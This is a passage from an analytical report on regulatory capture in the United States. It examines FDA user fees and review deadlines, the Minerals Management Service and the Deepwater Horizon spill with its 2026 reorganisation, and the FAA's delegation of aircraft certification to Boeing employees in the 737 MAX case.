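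This result cannot settle the question of fees either, because the OCC is also funded by fees and was stricter than the OTS. Closing the OTS also left banks with one fewer supervisor to switch to, which might have made the remaining ones bolder, but the study does not separate that effect from differences in staff, expertise or attitude.

To isolate the effect of fees, a researcher would need banks that pay the same supervisor different amounts for reasons unrelated to their risk. The OCC's fee schedule makes this hard, because large and badly rated banks pay more and also need more attention. The schedule also gives the agency a small financial reason to be strict, since a downgrade raises the fee if the bank stays with the OCC. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) studies funding directly, but it is a working paper. Manela's online list *Working papers*, last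 updated in August 2025, puts it under "Not so working papers", apart from his journal articles. The evidence that fees have a separate effect is therefore much weaker than the evidence that supervisors apply identical rules differently.

### Drug companies and the FDA's deadlines

A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new medicine in the United States, and no other agency can grant it. Giving up the American market would usually hurt the company far more than the FDA, so the added chance of departure in the formula above is close to zero.

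Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company pays the FDA a fee when it applies for approval of a drug. The fee is now more than $4 million for an application that includes clinical data, and the company owes it whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Before the act, companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, had complained for years about slow reviews. The fees let the agency hire more reviewers and work faster, and they now cover roughly two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

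In return, the FDA accepts performance goals. The best known are to act on 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of priority ones within six. Rejecting a drug also meets the goal, so the companies are paying for speed rather than approval. FDA officials negotiate the goals with the industry's trade associations before each renewal of the law and send them to Congress in a letter. Since 2007 the agency has also had to consult patient and consumer groups and publish minutes of its negotiations with the industry.

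Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, has studied whether the deadlines do harm. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008, he, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline, and that drugs approved in those months were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA researchers disputed the data. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, in a paper in the American Journal of Political Science.

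A hurried reviewer might miss a danger or accept too weak a warning on the label. But the difficult applications may also be the ones that take until the deadline, in which case those drugs would have caused more trouble anyway. Even if deadlines are the cause, Congress could have imposed them on an agency that charged no fees. The fees did give the industry a regular part in the negotiations where the FDA sets its goals. But patients also benefit when they get a good drug sooner, and Congress has openly renewed the arrangement six times, so it doesn't fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture well.

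Fee income also tempts a legislature to spend less of its own money. To guard against this, the drug fee law lets the FDA keep the fees only if Congress's own appropriation to the agency stays at or above its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. The FDA must also keep spending a minimum amount of appropriated money on drug review. But if Congress cut the appropriation below that 1997 level, the agency would lose its fees too. This is unlikely in ordinary years because the appropriation has long been well above that level, but a majority that wanted to cripple the agency could take away both sources of money with a single cut. Congress must also authorise the collection of the fees in each year's appropriations act, so the FDA still depends on the appropriations subcommittees.

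The FDA's power to charge these fees expires at the end of September 2027, and the agency must send Congress its recommendations for the next five years by January 15 of that year. If Congress let the law lapse, the FDA would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers. This gives the companies some bargaining power, but their own applications would wait longer for a decision if the fees lapsed, so a threat to let that happen is much less credible than a bank's threat to change its charter.

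## A regulator that also raised revenue: the Minerals Management Service

From 1982 to 2010, one agency in the Interior Department, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased tracts of the outer continental shelf, the seabed beyond state waters, where the United States controls the minerals. It also collected what the private companies leasing the tracts owed and enforced the safety rules for drilling. When a drilling regulator delays an offshore well, the government has to wait for its share of the oil, whereas it gives up almost no income when the Food and Drug Administration turns down a medicine.

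On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, causing an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig that killed 11 workers. An estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. By then Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had abolished MMS. People still disagree about whether the agency failed because the oil industry had captured it, because its three jobs conflicted, or because it did roughly what voters and Congress wanted.

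### Three jobs in one agency

An oil company bids a cash sum at auction for an offshore lease, pays rent while it explores, and then pays a royalty, which is a share of the value of what it produces. A royalty of one-eighth on oil worth $1.5 billion comes to $187.5 million, almost as much as MMS requested to run the whole agency in 1997.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) existed because of that money. Its *FY 1997 Budget Justification* traces the agency's origin to the Linowes Commission, an independent panel that had studied complaints about how the government collected royalties. According to an Interior Department press release in the Bureau of Indian Affairs archive, Secretary James Watt planned to respond with penalties of up to $10,000 a day for companies that broke security or reporting rules, and with a royalty management fund that would pay for itself. The original aim was to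 make oil companies pay what they owed.

Watt created the agency by order, and Congress never passed a law setting out its mission. Rebecca Watson, an assistant interior secretary under George W. Bush, told The Denver Post (2010) that this had led to "an insecure and rather secretive management style". A later secretary could also break up the agency without asking Congress, because no law had established it.

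Two appropriations supplied most of MMS's budget in 1996, and collections from non-federal sources supplied less than 8 percent, according to the agency. MMS therefore depended little on the money it collected, unlike a bank supervisor that loses income when a bank leaves. The pressure to keep oil revenue coming in came from the politicians above the agency and from the coastal states, which expected $97 million in shared mineral revenue in 1997.

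Congress also wanted more drilling for its own sake. The Deep Water Royalty Relief Act of 1995 waived royalties on new leases in the western and central Gulf where the water was deeper than 200 metres, giving up later income to get companies to explore sooner. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* recounts that MMS credited the act with record lease sales in 1997 and 1998.

### More wells, about the same number of inspectors

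The agency's resources did not grow with this work. Producing wells in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009. MMS had 55 inspectors in 1985 and 58 about twenty years later, when the inspectors had to travel farther and examine more complicated equipment.

In 1991, Congress gave MMS $196.0 million and 2,117 full-time positions for leasing and royalty management. For 1997, the agency requested $189.4 million in total, including its oil spill research. It described this as its smallest request since 1990, even though it had taken on more duties. Prices had also risen, so the real reduction was larger. The Clinton administration made the 1997 request, so Congress was not solely responsible for the reduction. By 2010, the agency employed about 1,600 people.

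Walter Cruickshank, the agency's deputy director, told investigators in November 2010, "We were starved." Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* reported after the spill that the industry and the Interior Department agreed the regulator needed a decent budget. By then, drillers needed officials to process permits and the public to trust the results.

The National Oil Spill Commission, a bipartisan panel that President Barack Obama appointed a month after the explosion, conducted the most thorough inquiry into the agency. It traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, which was responsible for the well, the rig owner Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton. Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, and Transocean's crew failed to divert the escaping gas away from the rig.

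The commission also found gaps in MMS's rules, in a passage that a law blog reprinted as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). MMS did not require a negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas can leak in. BP and Transocean ran one anyway and misread it, which contributed heavily to the blowout. MMS also had no detailed requirements for testing cement. More inspectors would not have closed these gaps, because inspectors can only enforce existing rules. Writing such rules takes engineers who understand deepwater wells, and the agency was short of those too.

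The commission blamed others besides MMS. It wrote that the industry, members of Congress and several administrations had either resisted stronger oversight and better funding or failed to support them.

### Rules that the industry wrote

The industry's influence is easiest to trace in the safety-management rule. A safety-management system requires a company to identify the hazards on each platform, write procedures for handling them, train its workers and check that the procedures work. It is meant to catch dangers that an inspector with a checklist would miss.

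The idea of leaving much of this to companies had respectable origins. In 1990 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, told MMS that the private operator was mainly responsible for safety and that the agency's programme should reinforce this. MMS adopted some of the committee's advice and pressed the industry to write a standard. In 1993 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, published the standard as a voluntary recommended practice.

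MMS had wanted more than a voluntary standard. The commission found that the industry was "an initial impediment" to the reforms the agency proposed in the early 1990s, as quoted in *API is compromised says deepwater report*, an article by Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels. The government made safety-management systems mandatory only after the spill, nearly two decades after the voluntary standard appeared.

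MMS also based many of its regulations on API standards. The commission thought these standards had become a "lowest common denominator" that almost any operator could meet, and that their weakness had undermined the whole federal regulatory system. API both wrote technical standards and lobbied against regulation, and these roles conflicted. A standard that half its members could not meet would have made its lobbying role harder.

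This gave the companies a different kind of power from having their employees perform official checks. MMS kept its own inspectors, but the industry had helped decide what they could check for. The industry had also slowed a specific safety measure by its own action, as Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires. It is much less certain that the measure would have prevented the blowout. BP already had elaborate safety policies, and the commission's chapter on industry in *Lessons Learned* describes how the company repeatedly failed to carry them out, including before a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery that killed 15 people.

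### The royalty-in-kind scandal

Some companies paid MMS their royalties in oil or gas instead of cash, and a group of about 50 employees, the Royalty in Kind programme, handled those payments. In September 2008, about two years before the spill, the Interior Department's inspector general published the results of investigations into misconduct in the group during the first half of the decade.

Nine of the 19 employees whom investigators accused had accepted gifts from the industry, including trips, parties and event tickets. Two of the nine had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. At least one employee had an undisclosed outside job. Three senior managers in the revenue division had ignored restrictions on former employees and arranged consulting work at MMS for two retired employees.

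The scandal defined the agency's reputation and influenced how many people later saw the oil spill. But the employees involved collected revenue and did not approve wells or inspect rigs, so their misconduct could not have directly affected the Macondo well. In May 2010, another inspector general's report found that safety inspectors in the Lake Charles, Louisiana, office had also accepted gifts from companies, mostly several years earlier. Neither report connects a gift to any decision about Macondo.

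### The case against capture

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) gives the usual account, that the fossil fuel industry exploited a weak regulator for years and this contributed to the disaster. The commission put more weight on the agency's structure. "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", it wrote, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. It concluded that combining the jobs had caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals that weakened the agency's effectiveness".

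Tyler Priest, a historian of the offshore oil industry, doubts that either capture or conflicting missions explains the failure. So does Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist whose work Moss and Carpenter discuss. Carrigan argues that MMS was following the politicians who oversaw it, and that they were following the public. To show this, he counted the congressional hearings at which someone from MMS or its successors testified and sorted them by subject, allowing a hearing to count under more than one.

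| Years | All hearings | Finding oil and gas | Leasing | Environment | Regulation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1995 | 77 | 28 | 25 | 41 | 22 | 24 |
| 1996–2009 | 41 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 20 |
| 2010 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| 2011 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 2012 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In the 14 years before the spill, only one hearing dealt substantially with regulation, and it was mainly about drilling on land. The laws that Congress passed from 1995 to 2009 encouraged exploration or aimed to increase revenue. A 2006 law required MMS to try to lease, within a year, 8.3 million acres, most of which had been off limits.

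Public opinion moved the same way. In April 1990, Gallup found that Americans preferred protecting the environment to economic growth by almost four to one. By early 2010, growth led by 15 percentage points. The spill reversed this for a few months, but by March 2011 growth led by 18 points. People also had little recent reason to worry. Offshore operations had spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years before 2010, compared with more than 430,000 in the ten years before that. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

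This evidence makes it hard to blame the industry for the agency's general enthusiasm for drilling, which presidents of both parties and a growing number of voters shared. The 2008 scandal is vivid, but it is weak evidence of industry influence on drilling policy because it involved a different office.

Carrigan's evidence is weaker on safety. Gallup asked people to choose between the environment and the economy, and someone who chose the economy might still have wanted companies to test their cement. A compulsory pressure test would have reduced oil production very little. The hearings show that Congress lost interest in regulation, but not why. The industry's lobbying may have helped keep the subject off the agenda, or legislators may have had no accident to ask about. Voters rarely thought about offshore safety, so they left the details to people who did, most of whom worked in the industry.

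The mission conflict also fits his account. If the public and Congress wanted more drilling, an agency that did both jobs would pass that pressure on to its safety staff more easily than a separate regulator would. The most likely explanation is that elected officials chose fast expansion and a small agency, while the companies and their trade association fought or weakened particular safety rules. On the evidence, capture was limited to those rules and does not explain all of the agency's failure.

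### What power the oil companies had

The oil industry never directly controlled the agency's budget. It had no vote on the appropriation, paid little of it, and could not move to a rival regulator. Nobody has found a document like Fannie Mae's memo about keeping its regulator in the appropriations process. In the mid-1990s, when the Clinton administration proposed breaking up much of MMS and selling the government's offshore royalties, the head of the National Ocean Industries Association called the sale "the most puzzling part of the proposal", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *MMS ABOUT-FACE ON DEVOLVEMENT STILL LEAVES MAJOR CHANGES AHEAD*. That reaction suggests the industry was not campaigning to close its regulator.

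The industry could influence the agency indirectly by supporting laws in Congress that opened more seabed to drilling, which increased the agency's workload without increasing its staff. As long as nobody pushed for more inspectors, companies did not need to lobby for cuts.

Revenue strengthened the industry's arguments. Companies decide how much to bid and when to drill, so officials who wanted the money had a reason to keep leases attractive and permits quick. A rule that slowed drilling also delayed income for the Treasury and the coastal states. The industry could point to this delay, and to jobs, without threatening anyone. The commission noted that people in the Gulf region understood well how much their economy depended on oil.

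Expertise was probably the companies' strongest advantage. They had developed the deepwater equipment and employed the engineers who understood it, while MMS had trouble keeping up. An official writing a rule on cement had to learn much of the subject from the companies the rule would bind. This is close to what Nolan McCarty's model of complex industries predicts.

### Splitting the agency

Salazar ordered MMS to be split up on May 19, 2010, while the well was still leaking. On June 18 he abolished it and moved its functions to a temporary bureau. A new Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over collecting money. In 2011 he divided what remained between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which handled leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which handled safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Ocean Energy Agency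 Appropriations, FY2016* (2016) reported that the three agencies administered more than 1.7 billion acres.

The commission called the early reorganisation a significant improvement but also wanted an independent safety authority and a regulator that funded itself. OSCA's *Assessing Progress* (April 2012), a follow-up by former members of the commission, reported that funding had increased but that Congress had done nothing to make the programme self-funding. ISHN, a safety trade magazine, reported from another of the group's reviews that Congress had not written the administrative safety reforms into law either. The new bureaus therefore had the same weakness as MMS, because they existed by a secretary's order that another secretary could reverse.

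Carrigan thinks the split was largely symbolic. The three kinds of staff worked together much as they had before, and it did nothing about the government's long-standing trouble in collecting royalties. Earlier reform plans had instead favoured putting everything in one place. He sees one advantage in a symbolic change, which is that it did not commit the government to a policy the public would stop wanting within a year.

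Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, noticed that once BSEE was separate, a safety official automatically attended the regular meetings between bureau heads and the department's political leaders. Before that, offshore safety had mostly come up only after an accident. This gain is modest, but safety staff can lose it without any change to a regulation.

### Putting it back together

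In April 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum announced that he would merge BOEM and BSEE. On July 10 he signed the order that did so, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. The new Marine Minerals Administration (MMA) leases the seabed, enforces safety rules and will oversee the first seabed mining in American waters. A separate office still collects royalties, so the merger reunites two of MMS's three jobs.

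One reason the department gives is that the two bureaus duplicated managers, computer systems and support staff, and already shared offices in several cities. It also thinks it can now pursue efficiency because the post-2010 safety rules remain in force. The order also states that reviews of the Deepwater Horizon disaster blamed operational failures by companies, "not organizational deficiencies within the former MMS".

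That last reason is only partly right. The commission did trace the blowout to the companies' mistakes, but it also called for fundamental reform in the structure of regulatory oversight to protect the regulators' political autonomy and technical expertise, a recommendation the department's order does not mention.

The argument about duplication would be more persuasive if the savings were going to inspection. At a hearing in May, Burgum said that he wanted "more inspectors" and was centralising communications, computing and personnel work to get more people into the jobs that mattered. The cuts he has proposed make this difficult. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that the two bureaus had about 1,500 full-time employees under Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, after buyouts and early retirements. The administration's budget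 for fiscal year 2027 would reduce that to 874, cut overall funding by 42 percent and cut oil spill research funding by 37 percent. Part of the overall cut comes from ending all work on renewable energy. The House's spending bill proposed smaller cuts of 20 percent for BOEM and 11 percent for BSEE, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), an article on the web page of Rep. Jared Huffman's office.

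A 2025 budget law requires many more lease sales, including five more off Alaska by 2032. BSEE's top safety official in Alaska wrote in a public comment in 2025 that cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels" for the leasing it already had. After the press reported his comment, the administration put him on leave. Other employees now have a reason to keep quiet about staff shortages, which will make it harder for Congress and the public to learn of them.

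Cruickshank is calmer than most critics. He says that safety can remain a priority in a single agency if its managers want it to be, and that staff who worked on wind farms could move to oil and gas. He also says that more lease sales will not strain the agency unless companies buy and drill. Others who dealt with the 2010 disaster object strongly. The commission's lead investigator called the plan "exceedingly reckless" (Stevenson, 2026, *‘Exceedingly reckless’: Deepwater Horizon vets slam Trump offshore overhaul*). Juliette Kayyem, who helped lead the federal response to the spill, thinks efficiency is the wrong measure, because safety rules for dangerous industries are supposed to slow things down.

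Democrats in Congress asked the Government Accountability Office on July 8 to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight. Senator Jeff Merkley had already accused Burgum of breaking the law by failing to notify Congress beforehand. Burgum signed the order on July 10.

James Noe, who lobbies for the National Ocean Industries Association, denies that the industry brought about the merger. He says the idea had been "floating around in the ether" since 2011, and that the oil industry never thought the original split necessary but did not much object to it. Seabed mining companies were more eager. A lobbyist for one of them, Odyssey Marine Exploration, said the industry had pushed for faster permits and "clearer lines of authority". The companies clearly stand to benefit, but on present evidence the merger is the work of an administration that wants more drilling and mining and had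 wanted to do this for years. The first Trump administration considered a merger in 2017. Showing a larger industry role would take documents like those from Fannie Mae.

The new agency has moved quickly on development. Within a week of the order, it published a proposed notice for the country's first offshore sale of critical minerals leases (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*). On August 3 the Interior Department, through the MMA, proposed loosening the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The department's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* page had promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks". Read narrowly, that promise covers only the transition itself, and the Arctic change is still a proposal.

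But the merger cannot have caused the Arctic proposal. Anchondo (2026) points out in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* that this is the second time a Trump administration has tried to relax these requirements, and BOEM and BSEE were still separate during the first attempt. Any effect of the merger is more likely to appear in inspections. The two bureaus carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, and Burgum's order requires the MMA's director to report on the inspection programme by July 2027.

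## Company employees who do the regulator's work: the FAA and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, leaves much of the checking at Boeing to Boeing's own employees. More than a thousand of them approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing pays their salaries. The offshore drilling regulator also depended on its industry, using standards that oil companies had written, but it sent its own inspectors to the platforms.

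A new airliner needs two kinds of FAA approval. A type certificate approves the design. An airworthiness certificate, issued for each aircraft at the end of production, confirms that the aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. Boeing's employees work on both. The 737 MAX crashes exposed failures in the design approvals, whereas the FAA later withdrew, and then gave back, Boeing's power to certify individual aircraft.

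### How delegation works

Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work to "a qualified private person", according to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*. Under the older system, the agency appointed individual engineers, called designated engineering representatives, to examine and test aircraft on its behalf. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants. Each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who supervised the work.

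The agency changed this with a rule, the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises a company instead of a person. The rule also widened the range of work that companies could do for the FAA and let more of them qualify. Boeing received its authorization in 2009. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how the system worked there:

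1. The FAA authorises the company after checking its staff, facilities and experience, and approves its manual of procedures.
2. The company forms a unit and chooses the members. The FAA plays little part in the choice when the company is as experienced as Boeing.
3. For each new design, the FAA decides which certification tasks to delegate. It is supposed to keep those that involve new or safety-critical features.
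4. Boeing's designers show that a part meets the regulations, and a unit member decides whether they have succeeded.
5. The FAA reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues the type certificate.

While doing the FAA's work, a unit member is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. The company must give members enough authority and protect them from interference, but it also supervises them and sets their pay.

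The 2005 rule also placed Boeing managers and advisers between the unit's engineers and the FAA's specialists, partly because the specialists had been receiving too many inquiries. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of aviation regulators that reviewed the 737 MAX for the FAA, concluded that this arrangement prevented the engineers from freely raising concerns with the agency. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check no longer existed.

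The older system, in which the FAA appointed designees one by one, also had weaknesses. The FAA rarely removed designees, and in one case it took more than three years to drop an engineer whose work had concerned the agency.

### The FAA office that supervises Boeing

When Boeing's authorization began, the FAA set up a special office in Seattle to oversee it. AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification* reported that the office would start with eight people, two of them engineers, and grow to roughly 30. Boeing then had about 400 in-house inspectors doing the regulator's work, or about 13 for each FAA employee the office would have at its planned full size.

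By 2019 the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, while the Boeing unit doing certification work for the FAA had about 1,500 members, or 33 for each FAA employee. Only 24 of the office's employees were engineers, and six of those were senior. Each of Boeing's airliner programmes had two FAA technical staff, some of them new engineers with little certification experience. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 employees in the office in 2020 and 47 in 2021.

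A small office can supervise a large unit if it checks the right things, but in 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA had no sound method for deciding how many supervisors it needed, and that the problems its supervisors identified were often paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, three unions representing its staff objected to a reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent. The FAA planned to rely more on audits after approval. The unions warned that these audits would probably miss unsafe designs, and that airlines would already be flying the aircraft by the time an unsafe design was found. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but their warning was specific and came before the crashes.

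### The 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. A fault in a single sensor could activate it.

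In 2013, the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks, about a third, to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated those too.

In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to move the aircraft's controls more forcefully, but it did not update the certification plans or tell the FAA office that supervised the company. The FAA group responsible for pilot training did not know about the redesign either, and it let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA's test pilots knew because the change affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the other offices.

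Members of Boeing's unit also knew things that the FAA did not. The House Transportation Committee identified four episodes:

- In 2013 a member approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing told the committee in 2020 that its team had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the same record shows that the name was for internal use.
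- In 2016 a member asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated again and again. Boeing decided that this broke no requirement, made minor adjustments and did not tell the FAA.
- Several members knew that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. They did not tell the FAA.
- In 2017 a member knew that a cockpit alert, which warns when two sensors disagree, did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing went on delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or the airlines.

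In two of these cases, members or their colleagues raised the problem inside Boeing, as the system encouraged. No rule required them to tell the FAA. The agency had delegated the work to save staff and lost information as a result. An FAA engineer who had heard about the 10-second response might have asked why Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react faster.

The committee believes that FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known all the details. That is plausible, but the FAA's own test pilots stayed silent, which shows that information could also get lost inside the agency. In its 2021 report *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process. However, the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately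 with adding new technology to an old model, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Delegation was therefore one of several causes.

### Pressure on the unit's members

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX certification work, Boeing surveyed its unit of employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. More than 520 members answered. Thirty-nine percent said they had felt undue pressure, and 80 percent of those had felt it more than once. Twenty-nine percent of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting it. Members blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving both Boeing and the FAA.

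About a third of the unit responded, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. But 39 percent of the 520 respondents is about 200 people, which is more than one in eight of the whole unit even if nobody else had felt pressure. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97 percent of employees in the survey understood how to report pressure, but that figure doesn't measure whether they felt safe reporting it.

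Pressure could also come from the FAA's own managers. During certification of the Boeing 787, an FAA engineer proposed a steel container for the aircraft's lithium batteries, which can catch fire. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which approved the batteries without a container. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container with a vent to the outside.

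A similar dispute arose over the MAX's rudder cable. Regulations require designers to minimise the danger from an engine that breaks apart in flight. In 1989 fragments from a failed engine disabled a DC-10's controls, and 112 people died when it crash-landed in Iowa. FAA specialists thought that fragments could also disable the MAX's rudder. In 2016 the FAA offered Boeing a way to comply without changing the design, and at least six specialists refused to agree. An expert panel supported them in January 2017, but the responsible manager accepted the design anyway, against the advice of at least 18 FAA officials. Managers are entitled to overrule their staff, but the committee found no persuasive answer to the specialists' objections.

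A contractor surveyed the FAA's safety organisation between October 2019 and February 2020, and only a quarter of its 7,147 employees replied. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 percent of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, and 54 percent thought the agency delegated inappropriately. Across the whole organisation, 71 percent of respondents said their immediate manager supported safety, and complaints were mainly about senior leaders.

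The FAA had known about the conflict of interest for years. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million over quality and compliance failures, and the FAA made the two most senior people in Boeing's unit stop advocating for the company. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the agency opened further inquiries into possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that, while the MAX was grounded, Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

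### Who gave Boeing this power

The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture". Some of the evidence meets Carpenter and Moss's definition. Boeing deliberately described MCAS as less novel than it was because it expected the FAA to examine a new system more closely, and the FAA examined MCAS less closely than it should have.

The delegation itself is harder to blame on Boeing. The FAA wrote the 2005 rule to make better use of its limited staff, under a power Congress had granted. The manufacturers' trade association, GAMA (2005), called the rule "a win-win situation for both the FAA and industry". In 2012 Congress told the agency to work with industry on improving certification. A committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee made recommendations, and the FAA responded with plans to expand the programme. By 2015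 manufacturers were asking for still more delegation, while the unions said the FAA lacked the staff to supervise what it had already delegated.

Congress went further in the FAA Reauthorization Act, which became law on October 5, 2018, about three weeks before the Lion Air crash. It required the FAA to fully delegate the functions listed in a company's approved manual, unless a later inspection or investigation showed that safety called for a limit. The FAA could still refuse to approve a manual, but once it had approved one, it needed evidence of a problem to take a task back. The act also required a central office to make decisions about delegation consistent, and the FAA set it up in 2019, according to the agency's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. The act came too late to affect the certification of the MAX, which the FAA had completed in March 2017, but it shows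 that Congress favoured more delegation just before the crashes.

Boeing also resisted new obligations through ordinary public procedures, much as the oil industry did when the offshore regulator proposed compulsory safety-management systems. When the FAA asked manufacturers about such systems in 2009, Boeing replied that it expected little benefit to its own safety and compliance, and suggested that voluntary adoption could make regulation unnecessary. The FAA required the systems of airlines in 2015 but did not require one of Boeing until April 2024, according to the Department of Transportation. By then Boeing had introduced one under its settlement with the agency.

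Boeing could influence the FAA without threatening its budget or choosing its staff, because it employed the people who did the agency's work and its managers controlled much of what those people passed on. Boeing also had a strong interest in speed, and its unit members had to consider their own pay and careers. FAA managers who sided with Boeing against their own specialists may have feared delay, trusted the company or disagreed with the specialists about the engineering, and the record of the rudder dispute does not show which.

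### The law of 2020 and the expert panel

Congress changed direction with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 27, 2020, which restricted the FAA from delegating work on safety-critical design features until the agency had verified the company's assumptions about how pilots would behave. From 2022 the FAA also had to approve the new unit members a company chose, a power it had largely given up in 2005. The act also required the agency to build its own expertise in human factors, the study of how people use and misuse equipment. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), said the aim was to return critical safety decisions to the FAA.

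The act also created a panel of experts from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and manufacturers. The panel interviewed more than 250 people, read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Boeing had moved the management of its unit away from its aircraft designers and appointed an ombudsperson, and the panel thought these changes had reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used for furloughs. Some engineers still reported in practice to their old supervisors, who could also take part in the annual audit of the engineers' work for the FAA.

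Senior managers' incentives had changed little. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 percent of executives' annual bonus for 2022.

The panel also heard of cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either. In these cases the unit members had taken a stricter position than the FAA managers, so delegated inspectors are not always more lenient than the government. A unit member who refuses an approval needs the FAA's support.

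Experienced people were leaving Boeing's unit, and the FAA had a similar problem with the staff who oversaw it. The panel recommended that the agency improve its efforts to keep experienced staff. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

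### Taking back the power to certify aircraft

The FAA stopped Boeing's unit from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. FAA employees issued the certificates instead. But Boeing's unit kept doing other work for the agency, including work on designs. In May 2022 the FAA also renewed Boeing's overall authorization for three years instead of the usual five, and listed improvements it wanted, including less interference with unit members.

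In August 2023, FAA officials who oversaw Boeing asked their superiors to let the company certify finished aircraft again, citing steady improvement in quality. The inspector general later found that the FAA's own data indicated a decline. Also in August 2023, a supplier shipped a fuselage with damaged rivets to Boeing's factory near Seattle. On January 5, 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of the aircraft built with that fuselage, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX, in flight over Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely.

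The accident is also a reason not to expect too much from government inspectors. Boeing had not been allowed to issue certificates for the MAX since 2019, so the FAA must have issued this plane's certificate itself. A final inspection may not reveal a mistake made earlier in assembly. After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production and carried out more unannounced audits.

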